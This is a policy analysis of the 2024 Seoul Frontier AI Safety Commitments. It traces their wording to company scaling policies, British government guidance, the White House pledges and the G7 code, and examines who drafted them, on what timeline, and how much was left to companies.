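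Some of these matches are closer than others. Paragraph I is broader than the companies' tests, since signatories should consider where they develop and deploy a model and how people might foreseeably misuse it. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't fit paragraph IV well. Under that paragraph, a company that can't bring the risk below its threshold must not develop or deploy the model, whereas Google DeepMind had left itself the option of adding further protocols instead.

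The agreement on paragraph II is also looser than it looks in the table. The companies mostly set their thresholds by capability, meaning what a model can do, but the Seoul signatories promised to identify the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable. Risk also depends on who can use the model, what safeguards surround it and how well society can defend itself. A company that knows its model can help an amateur build a weapon still has to decide how much risk to tolerate.

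In March 2024, the think tank IAPS examined Anthropic's early idea for a fourth safety level, which IAPS interpreted as the point where the risk of AI misuse in a field such as biosecurity equals the risk of misuse without AI. IAPS cited research that put the existing risk of a catastrophic biological event at around 1% a year. That is a hundred times the highest tolerance it had found in other industries for accidents on that scale. A company could therefore apply such a threshold faithfully and still accept a level of danger that those industries would reject.

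The contrast has limits, because OpenAI judged models partly by the risk remaining after safeguards, and Anthropic's levels also depended on conditions in the world. A model could drop from Anthropic's third level to the second if defences improved. The Seoul notes allow signatories to define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards, deployment setting, or other factors. That list covers all three existing policies and the British government's paper of October 2023, under which a company could start from an outcome it wanted to avoid when setting a risk threshold. The drafters may have chosen the list for that reason, but the sources contain no statement to that effect.

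The Seoul text has no equivalent of Anthropic's safety levels or OpenAI's scale from low to critical. It also doesn't list dangerous capabilities or set an interval between tests. Under Paragraph III, companies are expected to explain how they will choose safeguards, while METR's design had them commit in advance to particular ones. A signatory could comply with these paragraphs by adopting Anthropic's whole system or a much simpler policy with a single threshold.

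Governments were more specific in their own statement the next day. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations agreed to work together on thresholds for severe risks, including those from biological and chemical weapons. METR noted that the ministers' statement also covered autonomous replication. So governments could agree to name specific capabilities that week, but they were only beginning to develop shared thresholds and had none ready for the companies to adopt.

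The Seoul text is stricter than the older policies on one point. METR and Anthropic had each described circumstances in which a company might knowingly exceed its own limits because someone else was more dangerous. Paragraph IV has no such exception. The companies reserved the right to change their approaches as the science evolves, but promised to explain any change publicly.

### Did the companies "basically" agree to write such policies?

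The early summary of the Seoul commitments as a promise to write responsible scaling policies (RSPs) was still in use after the summit. *The current state of RSPs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post written more than a year after the idea of RSPs appeared, reported that several other companies had "committed to publish RSPs by February". The post describes the core of an RSP as a plan for assessing risk and a plan for safety practices that depend on the results. The summary is accurate by that definition, because paragraph I of the commitments covers risk assessment, and paragraphs II to IV tie safeguards, and in extreme cases a halt, to what the company finds.

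OpenAI's later conduct also fits the summary, because it treated an existing scaling policy as its answer to the Seoul promise. Just before the Paris summit, OpenAI (2025) reported on its voluntary commitments and described the same two limits, on deployment and on further development, that it had published in December 2023.

METR's definition of a responsible scaling policy is more demanding than the commitments. METR wanted a developer to specify which observations would show that continuing was unsafe, and which protections it would need before it could go on. A signatory could satisfy paragraph III by describing how it will select safeguards, without naming them. By METR's standard, the sixteen companies promised a document with the structure of a responsible scaling policy, but it could lack the contents that make one useful.

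The summary also leaves out parts of the Seoul text that have little to do with scaling policies, such as promises to help users recognise AI-generated images and to research risks to society. It also obscures differences among the signatories. METR had written its list of components mainly for developers trying to push the frontier, and offered simpler guidance to everyone else. The Seoul commitments apply the same paragraphs to G42 and Samsung Electronics as to OpenAI, and the definition of frontier AI excuses a company whose models lag behind.

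The text may also have drawn on the Emerging Processes paper, although the summary suggests that it came only from company policies. The paper contains most of the same ideas, and in places its wording is closer. In it, the UK government asked companies to assess "residual risk" after applying safeguards, and paragraph IV depends on whether "residual risks" would stay below the thresholds. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both written "post-mitigation" instead. "Residual risk" is an ordinary term in risk management, so the shared wording is only weak evidence.

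Other parts of the Seoul text have clearer parallels in the British paper than in the company policies. In the British paper, officials had proposed that companies consult outsiders, including government authorities, when setting thresholds. Paragraph II of the Seoul text, in AGORA's copy, calls for "input from trusted actors", including home governments as appropriate. Anthropic had planned to consult biosecurity experts about its thresholds, but its only promise to consult governments concerned the emergency exception. Google DeepMind was still exploring when to alert outside bodies. Paragraph VI also refers to "internal accountability and governance frameworks", where the British paper has "internal accountability and governance mechanisms". These overlaps, along with the nearly identical definition of frontier AI, suggest that someone working on the Seoul text knew the British paper or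 another document that repeated it.

The commitment to stop, however, resembles OpenAI's two limits and Anthropic's promise to pause more than it does the British wording. British officials had asked companies to proceed past a threshold only with the agreed safeguards in place, and to "make preparations to pause". Paragraph IV goes further and commits the signatories not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below the thresholds. IAPS, a think tank, had recommended something similar two months before the summit. It wanted other companies to adopt Anthropic's commitment to pause, and to keep adding safeguards until the risk fell below a threshold fixed in advance.

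The two routes were never fully separate, because companies, researchers and officials had been reading one another's work since 2023. Anthropic's first policy acknowledged British proposals, and the October 2023 version of METR's page cited a speech on responsible scaling by Michelle Donelan, the minister who had written to the companies. In its reply to her, Anthropic welcomed the government's support for responsible capability scaling, agreed that such a protocol was key to managing risk, and wrote, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". "This" could refer to the British government's advocacy or to Anthropic's own belief in such policies, so the sentence is poor evidence that officials prompted the policy.

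The evidence of British influence on Google DeepMind is clearer. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which announced the company's policy, already used the British phrase for such policies and linked it to the Emerging Processes paper. So even if a drafter at Seoul had copied an idea straight from Google DeepMind's framework, the idea could have come from a British government document published seven months earlier.

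## What did the text take from the White House commitments and the G7 code?

The list of eight best practices in the opening passage has a much clearer origin than the paragraphs on thresholds. It follows the eight pledges that the White House published in July 2023, in the same order and mostly in the same words. Each White House pledge has a short heading and a longer explanation. The Seoul drafters left out the explanations and cut the headings from about 160 words in total to about 100.

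| White House pledge | What the drafters did | What differs at Seoul |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming by insiders and outsiders | Changed | "Severe and novel threats" replaces a list of areas that included misuse, societal risks and national security |
| 2. Sharing information | Shortened | No mention of who shares, or of what they share |
| 3. Protecting model weights | Copied | Nothing |
| 4. Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | Copied, with one word changed | "Incentivize" replaces "incent" |
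| 5. Helping users recognise AI-generated sound and images | Shortened | No mention of watermarks or provenance (records of where content came from) |
| 6. Reporting what a model can and cannot do | Shortened | No mention of societal risks, fairness or bias |
| 7. Researching risks to society | Shortened and changed | No mention of bias, discrimination or privacy; limited to frontier AI |
| 8. Using frontier AI on great problems | Changed slightly | "The world's" challenges replace "society's"; "models" joins "systems" |

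The drafters made most of their cuts by deleting the examples, subjects or recipients at the ends of headings. They kept the other headings almost whole. This removed all the references to fairness, bias, discrimination and privacy. Someone may have wanted those subjects out of a text about severe risks, but ordinary condensing explains the cuts just as well, because the same trimming removed dangerous capabilities from the pledge on information sharing, and those are central to the rest of the document.

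The only substantial addition to the old red-teaming pledge is the phrase "severe and novel threats". It matches the companies' promise, a few lines earlier, of a safety framework "focused on severe risks", so somebody adapted the pledge to suit the new document.

The list also took some awkward grammar from the White House commitments. In the Seoul sentence, the first practice is a noun phrase, "internal and external red-teaming", while the other seven are infinitives such as "to invest". The first White House heading begins "Commit to internal and external red-teaming", and the other seven begin directly with the action. Deleting "Commit to" from the first heading and putting "to" before each of the others produces the uneven Seoul sentence. Someone writing a new list would be unlikely to break the pattern at the same point.

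### American spellings in a British text

AGORA's copy of the Seoul text mixes American and British English. The companies promise to "incentivize" reports of flaws, "prioritize" research and work "toward" information sharing, but they are also called "organisations" that may modify system "behaviours". The copy in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* has the same mixture, so AGORA's archivists did not introduce it. The UK Government's style guide prescribes British spelling and gives "organise" as its example. American spellings in a British government publication suggest that someone pasted in the list of promises from an American source.

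The spelling is a weaker clue than it first looks, because "organisation" and "behaviours" are the only words outside the list that British and American writers would spell differently. An editor could have converted an entirely American draft to British spelling and missed a couple of verbs.

Something similar seems to have happened to another summit document, the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). The Australian government's copy has "recognize" and "maximize". The UK Government's copy has "recognise" and "maximise" in the same passages, but still has the American "rigor" in the text and "toward" in the title.

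The list's order, wording and grammar already establish that it was copied, so the spelling adds only a little. It doesn't show who did the copying. An American company's lawyer could have pasted in the list, but so could a British civil servant with the White House document open, or a Korean official who normally writes American English. The copying also doesn't show who wanted the list in the text.

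### The origin of "unreleased model weights"

The phrase "unreleased model weights" appears twice in the Seoul text, once in the list and once in paragraph III, on mitigations. In the list, it comes straight from the third White House pledge, though it could look like a concession to companies such as Meta and the Technology Innovation Institute because it leaves them free to publish their weights.

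The wording on releasing model weights is weak evidence of a concession made for Seoul, because it is ten months older than the summit and Meta had already accepted it in Washington. In the fact sheet that accompanied the pledges, preserved as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), US officials wrote that companies should release weights "only when intended and when security risks are considered", which already allowed for deliberate release. A company may have asked for that allowance in 2023, though no source identifies one.

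Paragraph III is new text, so the White House pledges explain its limit to unreleased weights less fully. The drafters chose to keep that limit, perhaps to accommodate open-weight developers, or perhaps because they saw no point in guarding weights that are already public.

### What the G7 code contributed

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists eleven actions for developers of the most advanced AI. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) dates the code's publication to 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. Unlike the White House pledges, the code is guidance that governments wrote and organisations may choose to endorse.

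The G7 code draws on the White House commitments. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* describes it as building on existing commitments, including those made in Washington in July, and the wording supports this. The code and the White House commitments both call for insider threat detection programmes that match the protections for companies' "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets". Both also call for tests of whether models can copy themselves. When the Seoul text and the code share a phrase, the drafters of each may therefore have taken it from the White House commitments.

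Two wording changes between the White House commitments and the Seoul text are a better test of whether the drafters used the G7 code. The Seoul text and the code both have "incentivize" where the White House had "incent", and "the world's greatest challenges" where the White House had "society's". The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version that a second group of companies accepted in September, keeps the older wording in both places, so the Seoul drafters did not get the changes from there. They may have worked from the G7 code.

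The drafters could also have made both changes without the G7 code. "Incentivize" is the obvious replacement for "incent", and leaders used "the world's greatest challenges" in the Seoul Declaration on the same day. The list's item on information sharing uses "toward", as the White House commitments do, while the code uses "towards".

The code's more distinctive contributions, if any, are in its numbered paragraphs. Its fifth action is to "develop, implement and disclose AI governance and risk management policies". The White House pledges contain no equivalent. They commit companies to publish reports on new models, but not to publish their policies for managing risk, which is the central promise at Seoul.

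The Seoul text has other, shorter resemblances to the G7 code. The G7 governments asked developers to manage risks "across the AI lifecycle", a phrase that also appears in paragraph I of the Seoul text. They also asked developers to support international technical standards, which the companies agree in paragraph V to take into account. The phrase "robust security controls" appears in both the code and paragraph III.

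The G7 governments also wrote that organisations should not develop or deploy advanced AI in ways that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". This resembles the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the thresholds. But the code has no thresholds and does not specify how a developer would decide that a risk is too great.

These parallels don't prove borrowing, because the drafters could have found most of the same ideas in the companies' scaling policies or the Emerging Processes paper, and the matching phrases are only a few words long. The UK government says the Seoul text builds on both the White House pledges and the G7 code. A line-by-line comparison confirms this for the pledges, but for the code the main evidence is the government's own statement.

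The code may have mattered more politically. The G7 includes the United States, Canada and France, the home countries of eleven of the sixteen Seoul signatories. Habuka and Socol de la Osa note in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* that on 1 December 2023, G7 digital and technology ministers endorsed a wider policy package that included the code. Those three governments had therefore agreed before the Seoul summit that AI developers should disclose how they manage risk.

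Much of the G7 code is missing from the Seoul commitments, including its requests that developers respect democratic values and the rule of law, and protect personal data and intellectual property. The White House pledges, which the drafters followed much more closely, don't mention democratic values either, and there is no evidence that the drafters left them out to accommodate the Chinese company Zhipu.ai.

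Governments did not treat the Seoul text as a replacement for the G7 code. In the Seoul Declaration, leaders promise to continue supporting the code's use, but in the next sentence they only "note" the companies' new commitments.

### What reuse offered, and to whom it was new

The drafters reused eight promises from the White House list, which most of the signatories had already accepted. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) records three rounds of signatures, two of them before Seoul.

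| Accepted the White House pledges before Seoul? | Seoul signatories of May 2024 |
|---|---|
| Yes, in July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Yes, in September 2023 | Cohere, IBM |
| No | G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |

The Seoul hosts, Britain and South Korea, also knew the White House commitments. According to the July 2023 fact sheet in AGORA, the US government had consulted twenty other governments about the commitments by the day it announced them, including both hosts, Canada, France and the United Arab Emirates. Apart from the United States, China was the only home country of a Seoul signatory that the fact sheet did not name.

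Some companies wanted fewer separate initiatives. In the UK government's announcement, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president for global affairs, looked forward to "continued streamlining of international initiatives". Amazon's general counsel, David Zapolsky, called the Seoul commitments "in many ways" the culmination of a multi-year effort to establish global norms. Reusing earlier text would suit companies with these views, but neither man said he had asked for it.

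The Seoul list added little for the nine companies that had already accepted the White House pledges. It repeats those pledges in less detail, and the companies had told the White House that they intended to keep them until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

The American pledges were new to the other seven companies. Only one of them, xAI, was American, so the list mainly extended the pledges to companies based elsewhere. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, though, Mistral AI had already agreed at Bletchley to let governments test models before and after deployment. The seven accepted only the short version of the pledges, without the detailed undertakings in the White House explanations.

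Nvidia, one of the four companies that joined the Seoul commitments in February 2025, had already accepted the American pledges (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023).

Identically worded promises could cover different models, because each text defined its scope differently. The July White House commitments applied to models more advanced than the best then released. For the companies that signed in September, they applied to models more advanced than the company's own best. Cohere and IBM therefore took on duties whenever they surpassed their own earlier models, even if they remained well behind OpenAI. At Seoul, they promised to apply the practices to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. This scope is slightly broader than July's, because it includes models that only equal the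 frontier, but for a company behind the leaders it is narrower than September's.

Repeating an old promise could still be useful if companies had not yet kept it, and the evidence on whether they had is mixed. Wang and colleagues divided the White House pledges into 30 yes-or-no tests and scored sixteen companies, nine of which also signed at Seoul, on what each had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

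The companies' average score for protecting model weights was 17%. Eleven companies scored zero, including Cohere, IBM, Inflection AI and Meta. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. But the signatories had described protecting weights as a current best practice in May 2024, and seven months later most of the companies in the study had published nothing that would let an outsider check whether they were doing it.

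Wang and colleagues partly blamed the wording of the White House pledges, which they considered too vague about what a company must do to fulfil them. They took the text of their 30 tests directly from the pledges, often from the explanations beneath the headings. More than half of those tests depend on details that the Seoul drafters left out, such as bug bounties, limits on which staff can access the weights, and published results of safety evaluations. An outsider scoring companies on the Seoul list alone would therefore have much less to test.

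## Who wrote the text, who was consulted, and how long did they have?

The official accounts of the Seoul commitments don't name the people who wrote the text, and they differ slightly on where it came from.

About six months after the announcement, AISI's director, Ilott, and its chief technology officer, Leung, repeated the British wording. "We secured commitments from 16 AI companies," they wrote in *Our First Year*, a post marking the institute's first anniversary. Other people quoted in the British press release, and the archivists at AGORA, gave versions that differ from both the British "secured" and the Korean "established."

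| Who | Words used | Who gets the credit |
|---|---|---|
| UK government | "secured commitment from 16 global AI tech companies" | The two governments, for obtaining the promises |
| Lee Jong Ho, Korean science minister | "established by global AI companies in collaboration with" the governments | The companies, with government help |
| Ilott and Leung, AISI | "we secured commitments" | AISI, or the British government as a whole |
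| Beth Barnes, founder of METR | "leadership in establishing these commitments" | The two governments |
| Aidan Gomez, chief executive of Cohere | "leadership developing a framework" | The two governments |
| AGORA | "proposed by a private-sector company" | A company |

Lee and Barnes used the same verb in the same press release and gave opposite answers. Barnes was congratulating the hosts, and Lee may have wanted to present the commitments as the industry's own, since he went on to say that he expected companies to carry them out. Neither was trying to record how the text was drafted. Gomez comes closer than any other company executive in the release to naming an author, but by "framework" he could have meant British policy in general. AGORA's label is the weakest evidence. The same entry describes the commitments as "not yet enacted", which suggests a form designed for bills, and a second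 editor had not yet reviewed the summary.

The companies' wording is weak evidence that the governments wrote the text. David Zapolsky wrote that Amazon was proud to "endorse" the commitments, and Anna Makanju of OpenAI used the same verb. It would be odd for a company to say it endorsed its own draft, but natural if a group had agreed on the text together.

The simplest explanation for most of this is that officials wrote and circulated a text, and companies commented on it before signing. That would also explain the British vocabulary in the numbered paragraphs. But this is an inference, and these statements could all be true even if a company or an industry body supplied the first draft.

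### The documented roles

DSIT published the commitments and issued the press release, and its minister, Michelle Donelan, co-chaired the ministers' session with Lee. Her department had already contacted seven of the signatories in September 2023 to request their safety policies. The only meeting with industry shortly before the summit with a known date took place on 14 May 2024, a week before the announcement. According to techUK's *Key Outcomes of the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Donelan joined more than 50 senior people from the trade association's member companies to discuss their hopes for Seoul. The association's account of the meeting does not mention the commitments, and a meeting that large would have been poorly suited to negotiating them.

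Officials showed the text, or a good summary of it, to people outside government before publication. They collected statements from 22 of them for the press release, 13 from representatives of signatories and nine from representatives of universities, research groups and other bodies. Some of the nine knew what the text contained. Yi Zeng, who directs the Center for Long-term AI in China, mentioned risk thresholds and assessing risk across a system's full life, both of which are in the text's opening paragraphs. There is no sign that anyone asked Zeng for changes.

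AISI's part is harder to determine because Ilott and Leung's "we" could mean the institute or the government it belonged to. In the same post, they called the ministers' statement of 22 May a "negotiated text" but did not describe the company commitments that way. They may have meant nothing by the difference, or they may have meant that the companies bargained less over their text than the governments did over theirs.

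The record documents little more than a ceremonial role for the prime minister's office. Rishi Sunak co-chaired the leaders' session with President Yoon and supplied the first quotation in the release. His office did have access to the companies. *From Turing to Tomorrow* reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI met him in May 2023 and argued that Britain could lead a summit. It also says Matt Clifford led preparations for Bletchley, but it names nobody with the same job for Seoul. Yoon's office appears in the record only as co-chair.

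The companies' involvement before signing is almost undocumented. On 20 May, Tom Lue, general counsel and head of governance at Google DeepMind, published *Looking ahead to the AI Seoul Summit* (Lue, 2024). He suggested that participants agree a roadmap for developing shared tests of frontier models, and wrote that shared frameworks for risk management would be important too. He did not mention the commitments, which his company signed and he publicly praised the next day. He must have known about them when he wrote, or learned of them within hours, and a press embargo would easily explain the omission. A company's silence before 21 May is therefore poor evidence that it did not contribute to the text.

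Lue also described the work of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023. The Forum was discussing with the British and American safety institutes best practices for evaluating models. This documents contact between an industry group and AISI just before the summit, but the contact was about testing, not the text of the commitments. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole, wrote in the press release that he looked forward to turning the commitments into practice. He did not claim to have helped draft them.

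METR's influence came through its earlier work on responsible scaling policies. Barnes wrote that she was excited to see "many parties agreeing to set out such red lines". This reads like an observer's comment, though a discreet adviser might have written the same.

GovAI's researchers had publicly proposed something very like the Seoul commitments. In *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*, Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues recommended that organisers ask companies to keep developing their safety policies, share updated versions at each summit and commit to following them. They thought commitments based on capability thresholds "particularly promising", and cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies as models. They also suggested explicit promises like those the White House had obtained, and wanted more companies from outside the United States and Britain to take part. Each of these ideas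 has a counterpart at Seoul. The signatories promised thresholds and internal governance to honour them, repeated the White House list, and included companies from South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and China.

The organisers did not adopt everything the GovAI researchers had proposed. The researchers had suggested that independent experts might comment every year on what the companies published, and that the British government might update its Emerging Processes paper. The Seoul text has no annual review by independent experts, and it sets a publication deadline at only one summit.

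GovAI lent staff to DSIT and AISI during 2024, so its proposals could easily reach officials. But METR, the think tank IAPS and the British government itself had already recommended most of the same things, and an official could have arrived at this design without reading GovAI's version. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director and the first author of the proposals, predicted in a statement for the press release that the commitments would speed up shared standards, but he did not claim any part in writing the commitments.

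Other advice for the summit had no visible effect on the companies' text. The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* urged governments to prohibit long-term planning AI agents until developers could prove them safe, and to ban the open release of any model trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The Seoul commitments contain neither an outright ban nor a limit based on computing power.

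Several kinds of unchecked records could still identify a drafter: freedom-of-information releases, parliamentary answers about the negotiations, the Korean ministry's statements in Korean, and the Frontier Model Forum's publications.

### South Korea's part, and its separate pledge

No source attributes a particular provision of the commitments to South Korea, which is not a G7 member and so had not helped adopt the group's code. Two Korean companies, Samsung Electronics and Naver, signed the commitments. The Korean government may well have recruited them, though no source reports this. The British press release quoted representatives of thirteen of the sixteen signatories, but none from Samsung, Naver or Mistral AI.

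Korean ministers put more visible effort into another document, the Seoul AI Business Pledge. Lee announced it on 22 May with representatives of Korean and foreign companies, as The Asia Business Daily's *"Commitment to Responsible AI Development" ... Global AI Companies' 'Seoul Business Pledge'* reported. The announcement came at the AI Global Forum, which was technically a separate conference but, according to CSIS, ran at the same time and place as the summit, with mostly the same participants. The Korea Times (2024) listed the 14 companies and called the pledge voluntary.

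| Company group | Companies |
|---|---|
| Joined both the Seoul commitments and the Business Pledge | Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics |
| Joined only the Business Pledge | Adobe, Kakao, KT, LG AI Research, Salesforce, SK Telecom |
| Joined only the Seoul commitments in May 2024 | Amazon, G42, Inflection AI, Meta, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu.ai |

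The pledge covers more than severe risk. The Jakarta Post's *Leading AI firms pledge responsible tech development* (2024) reported that the companies promised to continue research that promotes responsible development and to "minimize risks". The Korea Times also reported a promise to promote diversity and inclusion so that everyone can benefit from AI. This matched the Korean government's account of the event. Prime Minister Han Duck-soo told the forum that its priority themes were safety, innovation and inclusion, and that the three were closely connected.

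The Guardian's *TechScape* (2024), a newsletter by a reporter who attended the summit, suggested a reason for having two pledges. The focus on frontier AI had "slightly short-changed the South Korean technology sector", because only Samsung and Naver had signed the first pledge, whereas six of the 14 companies in the second were Korean. The reporter called this "my guess, for what it's worth", and it should be treated as one. The numbers are right, and a host government would naturally want more than two of its own companies to take part. But there is no evidence that LG, Kakao or the two telecoms companies tried to join the Seoul commitments and failed. The frontier definition alone wouldn't have kept them out either, since it didn't stop a company behind the leaders from signing. The Korean government may simply have wanted a document about innovation and inclusion as well as one about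 safety.

The two hosts also publicised different achievements. British officials announced the Seoul commitments with a comment from Sunak and offered journalists in Seoul an interview with Donelan. The Guardian's reporter thought the English-language press had barely covered the Business Pledge, although The Jakarta Post, which publishes in English, made it the day's main news.

Neither host could have required companies by law to publish safety frameworks, so both governments had to rely on voluntary promises. The British government said in February 2024 that it expected every country to want binding rules for the most capable systems eventually, but it kept its existing approach for the time being. South Korea had struggled to pass AI legislation before the summit, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *South Korea's Tech Prowess Takes Centre Stage at AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

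### From Bletchley to Seoul in 201 days

The timetable began on 2 November 2023, the last day of the Bletchley summit. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) records the plan for summits in South Korea and France, along with an early form of the idea behind the Seoul commitments. Participants had discussed the safety policies that seven companies published before Bletchley, and had urged all frontier developers to consider building trust by further developing and publishing such policies.

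The same document also lists more ambitious ideas for later summits. Several participants thought voluntary commitments would eventually have to become law. Some suggested that, once a model reached certain capability thresholds, its developer should have to prove it safe before deployment. The Seoul commitments also make deployment depend on thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has met them. The commitments are therefore closer to the request for published policies than to the proposal that developers prove safety to somebody else.

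| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 November 2023 | Bletchley closes, and the UK government announces the summits in South Korea and France |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework, the second of the three company policies that existed at Seoul |
| Exact date unclear, after OpenAI's framework | Garfinkel and colleagues propose company commitments for the Korean summit |
| February 2024 | The British government says binding rules may be needed eventually |
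| 14 May 2024 | Donelan meets businesses at techUK |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework, and an international panel its interim report on AI safety |
| 20 May 2024 | Lue sets out Google DeepMind's hopes for the summit |
| 21 May 2024 | The two governments announce the Seoul commitments |
| 22 May 2024 | Ministers agree their statement, and 14 companies announce the Business Pledge |

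No source gives the date when drafting began or when companies first saw a text. The drafters had at most the 201 days between the two summits to write a text specific to Seoul, and they could have worked for most of that time or for only a few weeks in spring. They could also have started from existing material, since the White House list needed little more than cutting. The longest gap in the table, from February to the middle of May, is a likely time for consultation with companies, but that is a guess based on the absence of other events.

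The end of the drafting is easier to date. The Guardian's reporter counted six agreements in less than 24 hours and wrote that they were "largely set in stone before delegates even arrived". The reporter was describing all six and named no source, but the press release supports the claim for the Commitments. Officials could not have obtained its 22 statements, some of which refer to specific provisions, from people on several continents if the main terms had still been open on the morning of 21 May. The companies had signed by the time leaders met in Seoul that evening.

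Any bargaining over the Seoul commitments took place privately between officials and companies before the summit, not among the ministers and executives who met in South Korea. The Guardian's reporter saw the summit's real contribution as "a hard deadline and a stage", which gave everyone a reason to sign. A fixed date helps the side that wants an agreement, because a company that holds out risks being left off a list that includes its competitors. It also helps the side that wants loose terms, because officials can't argue about a clause for another month when a prime minister is ready to make an announcement. The published record doesn't show which of these pressures was stronger at Seoul.

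### Leaving the frameworks for Paris

The governments asked companies to agree on an outline at Seoul and publish their frameworks by the French summit. The timetable made this the obvious choice, because only three of the signatories had finished scaling policies. Asking for all sixteen on 21 May would have produced either a much shorter list of companies or hurried documents, like many of the answers the British government had received in 2023.

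Writing a framework is also hard. GovAI, which later advised some of the companies, called it "a considerable challenge" to set thresholds and keep below them, and expected it to need significant scientific study. In November 2024, GovAI and AISI held a conference where about 100 people from the signatories, universities and civil society discussed how to do it, and researchers presented 51 papers. Experts were still debating how a company could identify the point at which risk becomes intolerable, which the signatories had already promised to do.

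Deferral also had a diplomatic use, since a promise due in France gave companies something to deliver at the French meeting. Garfinkel and colleagues had warned that summit series tend to lose momentum, and had recommended commitments that would carry work from one summit to the next. In the press release, Reid Hoffman, co-founder of Inflection AI, said he looked forward to discussing his company's framework in France. This doesn't prove that officials chose the deadline for that reason.

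The companies' deadline was the French summit rather than a fixed date, so any delay to the summit would give them longer. At Bletchley, the British government expected France to host about a year later, in November 2024, which would have given the companies roughly five and a half months after Seoul. By May 2024 the French summit had already moved to early 2025. It opened on 10 February, 265 days after the Seoul announcement, so the companies had more time to write their frameworks than the two governments had between Bletchley and Seoul to organise the commitments.

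Governments postponed their own half of the work to the same date. On 22 May, Donelan said that companies would set thresholds beyond which they wouldn't release a model, while countries would work together on where risks become severe. In the press release that quoted her, the UK government said countries aimed to develop proposals with companies, academics and civil society before the French summit. Knowing what governments count as severe would help a company decide how much severe risk is intolerable, but on this schedule companies had to write their frameworks before governments had finished defining it. The dangerous capabilities that ministers named that week did give companies a starting point.

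The British ministers who obtained the commitments left office before they could hold the companies to them. Sunak called a general election on 22 May, the day the summit ended, and Labour won it in July. Dods Political Intelligence's *AI Seoul Summit Rundown* noted at the time that the election had overshadowed the summit, and raised the question of how a Labour government would reconcile its own AI policy with commitments obtained at the end of its predecessor's term. The new government kept the commitments and added four companies to the list.

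The weakness of letting companies fill in an outline later is that some may not do it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (November 2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had still published no framework nine months after the Paris deadline. The eight include all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai. MiniMax and 01.ai had joined only three days before the Paris summit opened, so they could hardly have met the original deadline, but Zhipu.ai had the full 265 days. If companies had been required to present a framework in order to sign, those without one would at least have been left off the list until they wrote it.

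### A drafting process that outsiders could follow

The European Union drafted a comparable document differently, publishing successive drafts in 2024 and 2025. The document is a code of practice that sets out how companies can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. The Act places legal duties on companies that make general-purpose AI models, with further duties where a model poses systemic risk. The code overlaps in part with the Seoul commitments, including on how a developer should assess and reduce severe risks.

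Readers can compare two of those drafts to see whether a provision became weaker, stronger or more precise, and roughly when, but they can't do this with the Seoul text. The EU process also had named participants. GovAI reported that its policy director, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair for drafting the part of the code on systemic risk. Anderljung also co-wrote GovAI's proposals for the Korean summit, but no comparable record shows whether he or anyone else outside government worked on the Seoul text.

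Public drafts can show that a clause changed without showing who asked for the change, and companies can still lobby in private between versions. The two processes also had different purposes. The EU was explaining how to comply with a law, so companies had reason to take part whether or not they liked a draft. DSIT and the Korean government needed companies to volunteer by a fixed date. Publishing an early version could have let hesitant companies organise against particular clauses, or shown the press which of them had declined to sign.

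## What was left to companies on thresholds, testing and stopping?

In paragraphs I to VI of the Seoul commitments, the companies promise to cover certain subjects in their safety frameworks but keep nearly all the decisions. Each company chooses its own thresholds, decides when to test its models, picks the safeguards, and judges whether they are enough. Governments and independent experts may advise, but a company doesn't need their approval.

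Under each outcome, the drafters mostly used "will" for promises and "should" for recommendations, which make up much of the detail. In AGORA's copy, paragraphs I to VI contain "should" six times and "as appropriate" three times. None of these appear in paragraph IV, which covers what happens when a model reaches a threshold.

| Paragraph | What companies promise | What they may decide, or only "should" do | Compared with the Emerging Processes paper |
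|---|---|---|---|
| I. Assessing risk | To assess risk across a model's life, including before deployment | When to assess before and during training; whether to use outside test results | Looser before and during training |
| II. Thresholds | To set thresholds and check how close models come to them | What to measure and how much risk to accept; consulting governments; explaining the choice | Looser on how others could check a breach, firmer on explaining the choice |
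| III. Mitigations | To explain how they will choose and apply safeguards | Which safeguards to use, and how strong they must be | Looser, because officials had asked for specific safeguards in advance |
| IV. Reaching a threshold | To set out procedures, and to stop if safeguards can't keep risks below the threshold | Whether the remaining risk is low enough | Looser on having safeguards in place first, firmer on stopping |
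| V. Improving | To keep investing in their ability to do all this | How much to invest; how to monitor safeguards | Similar |
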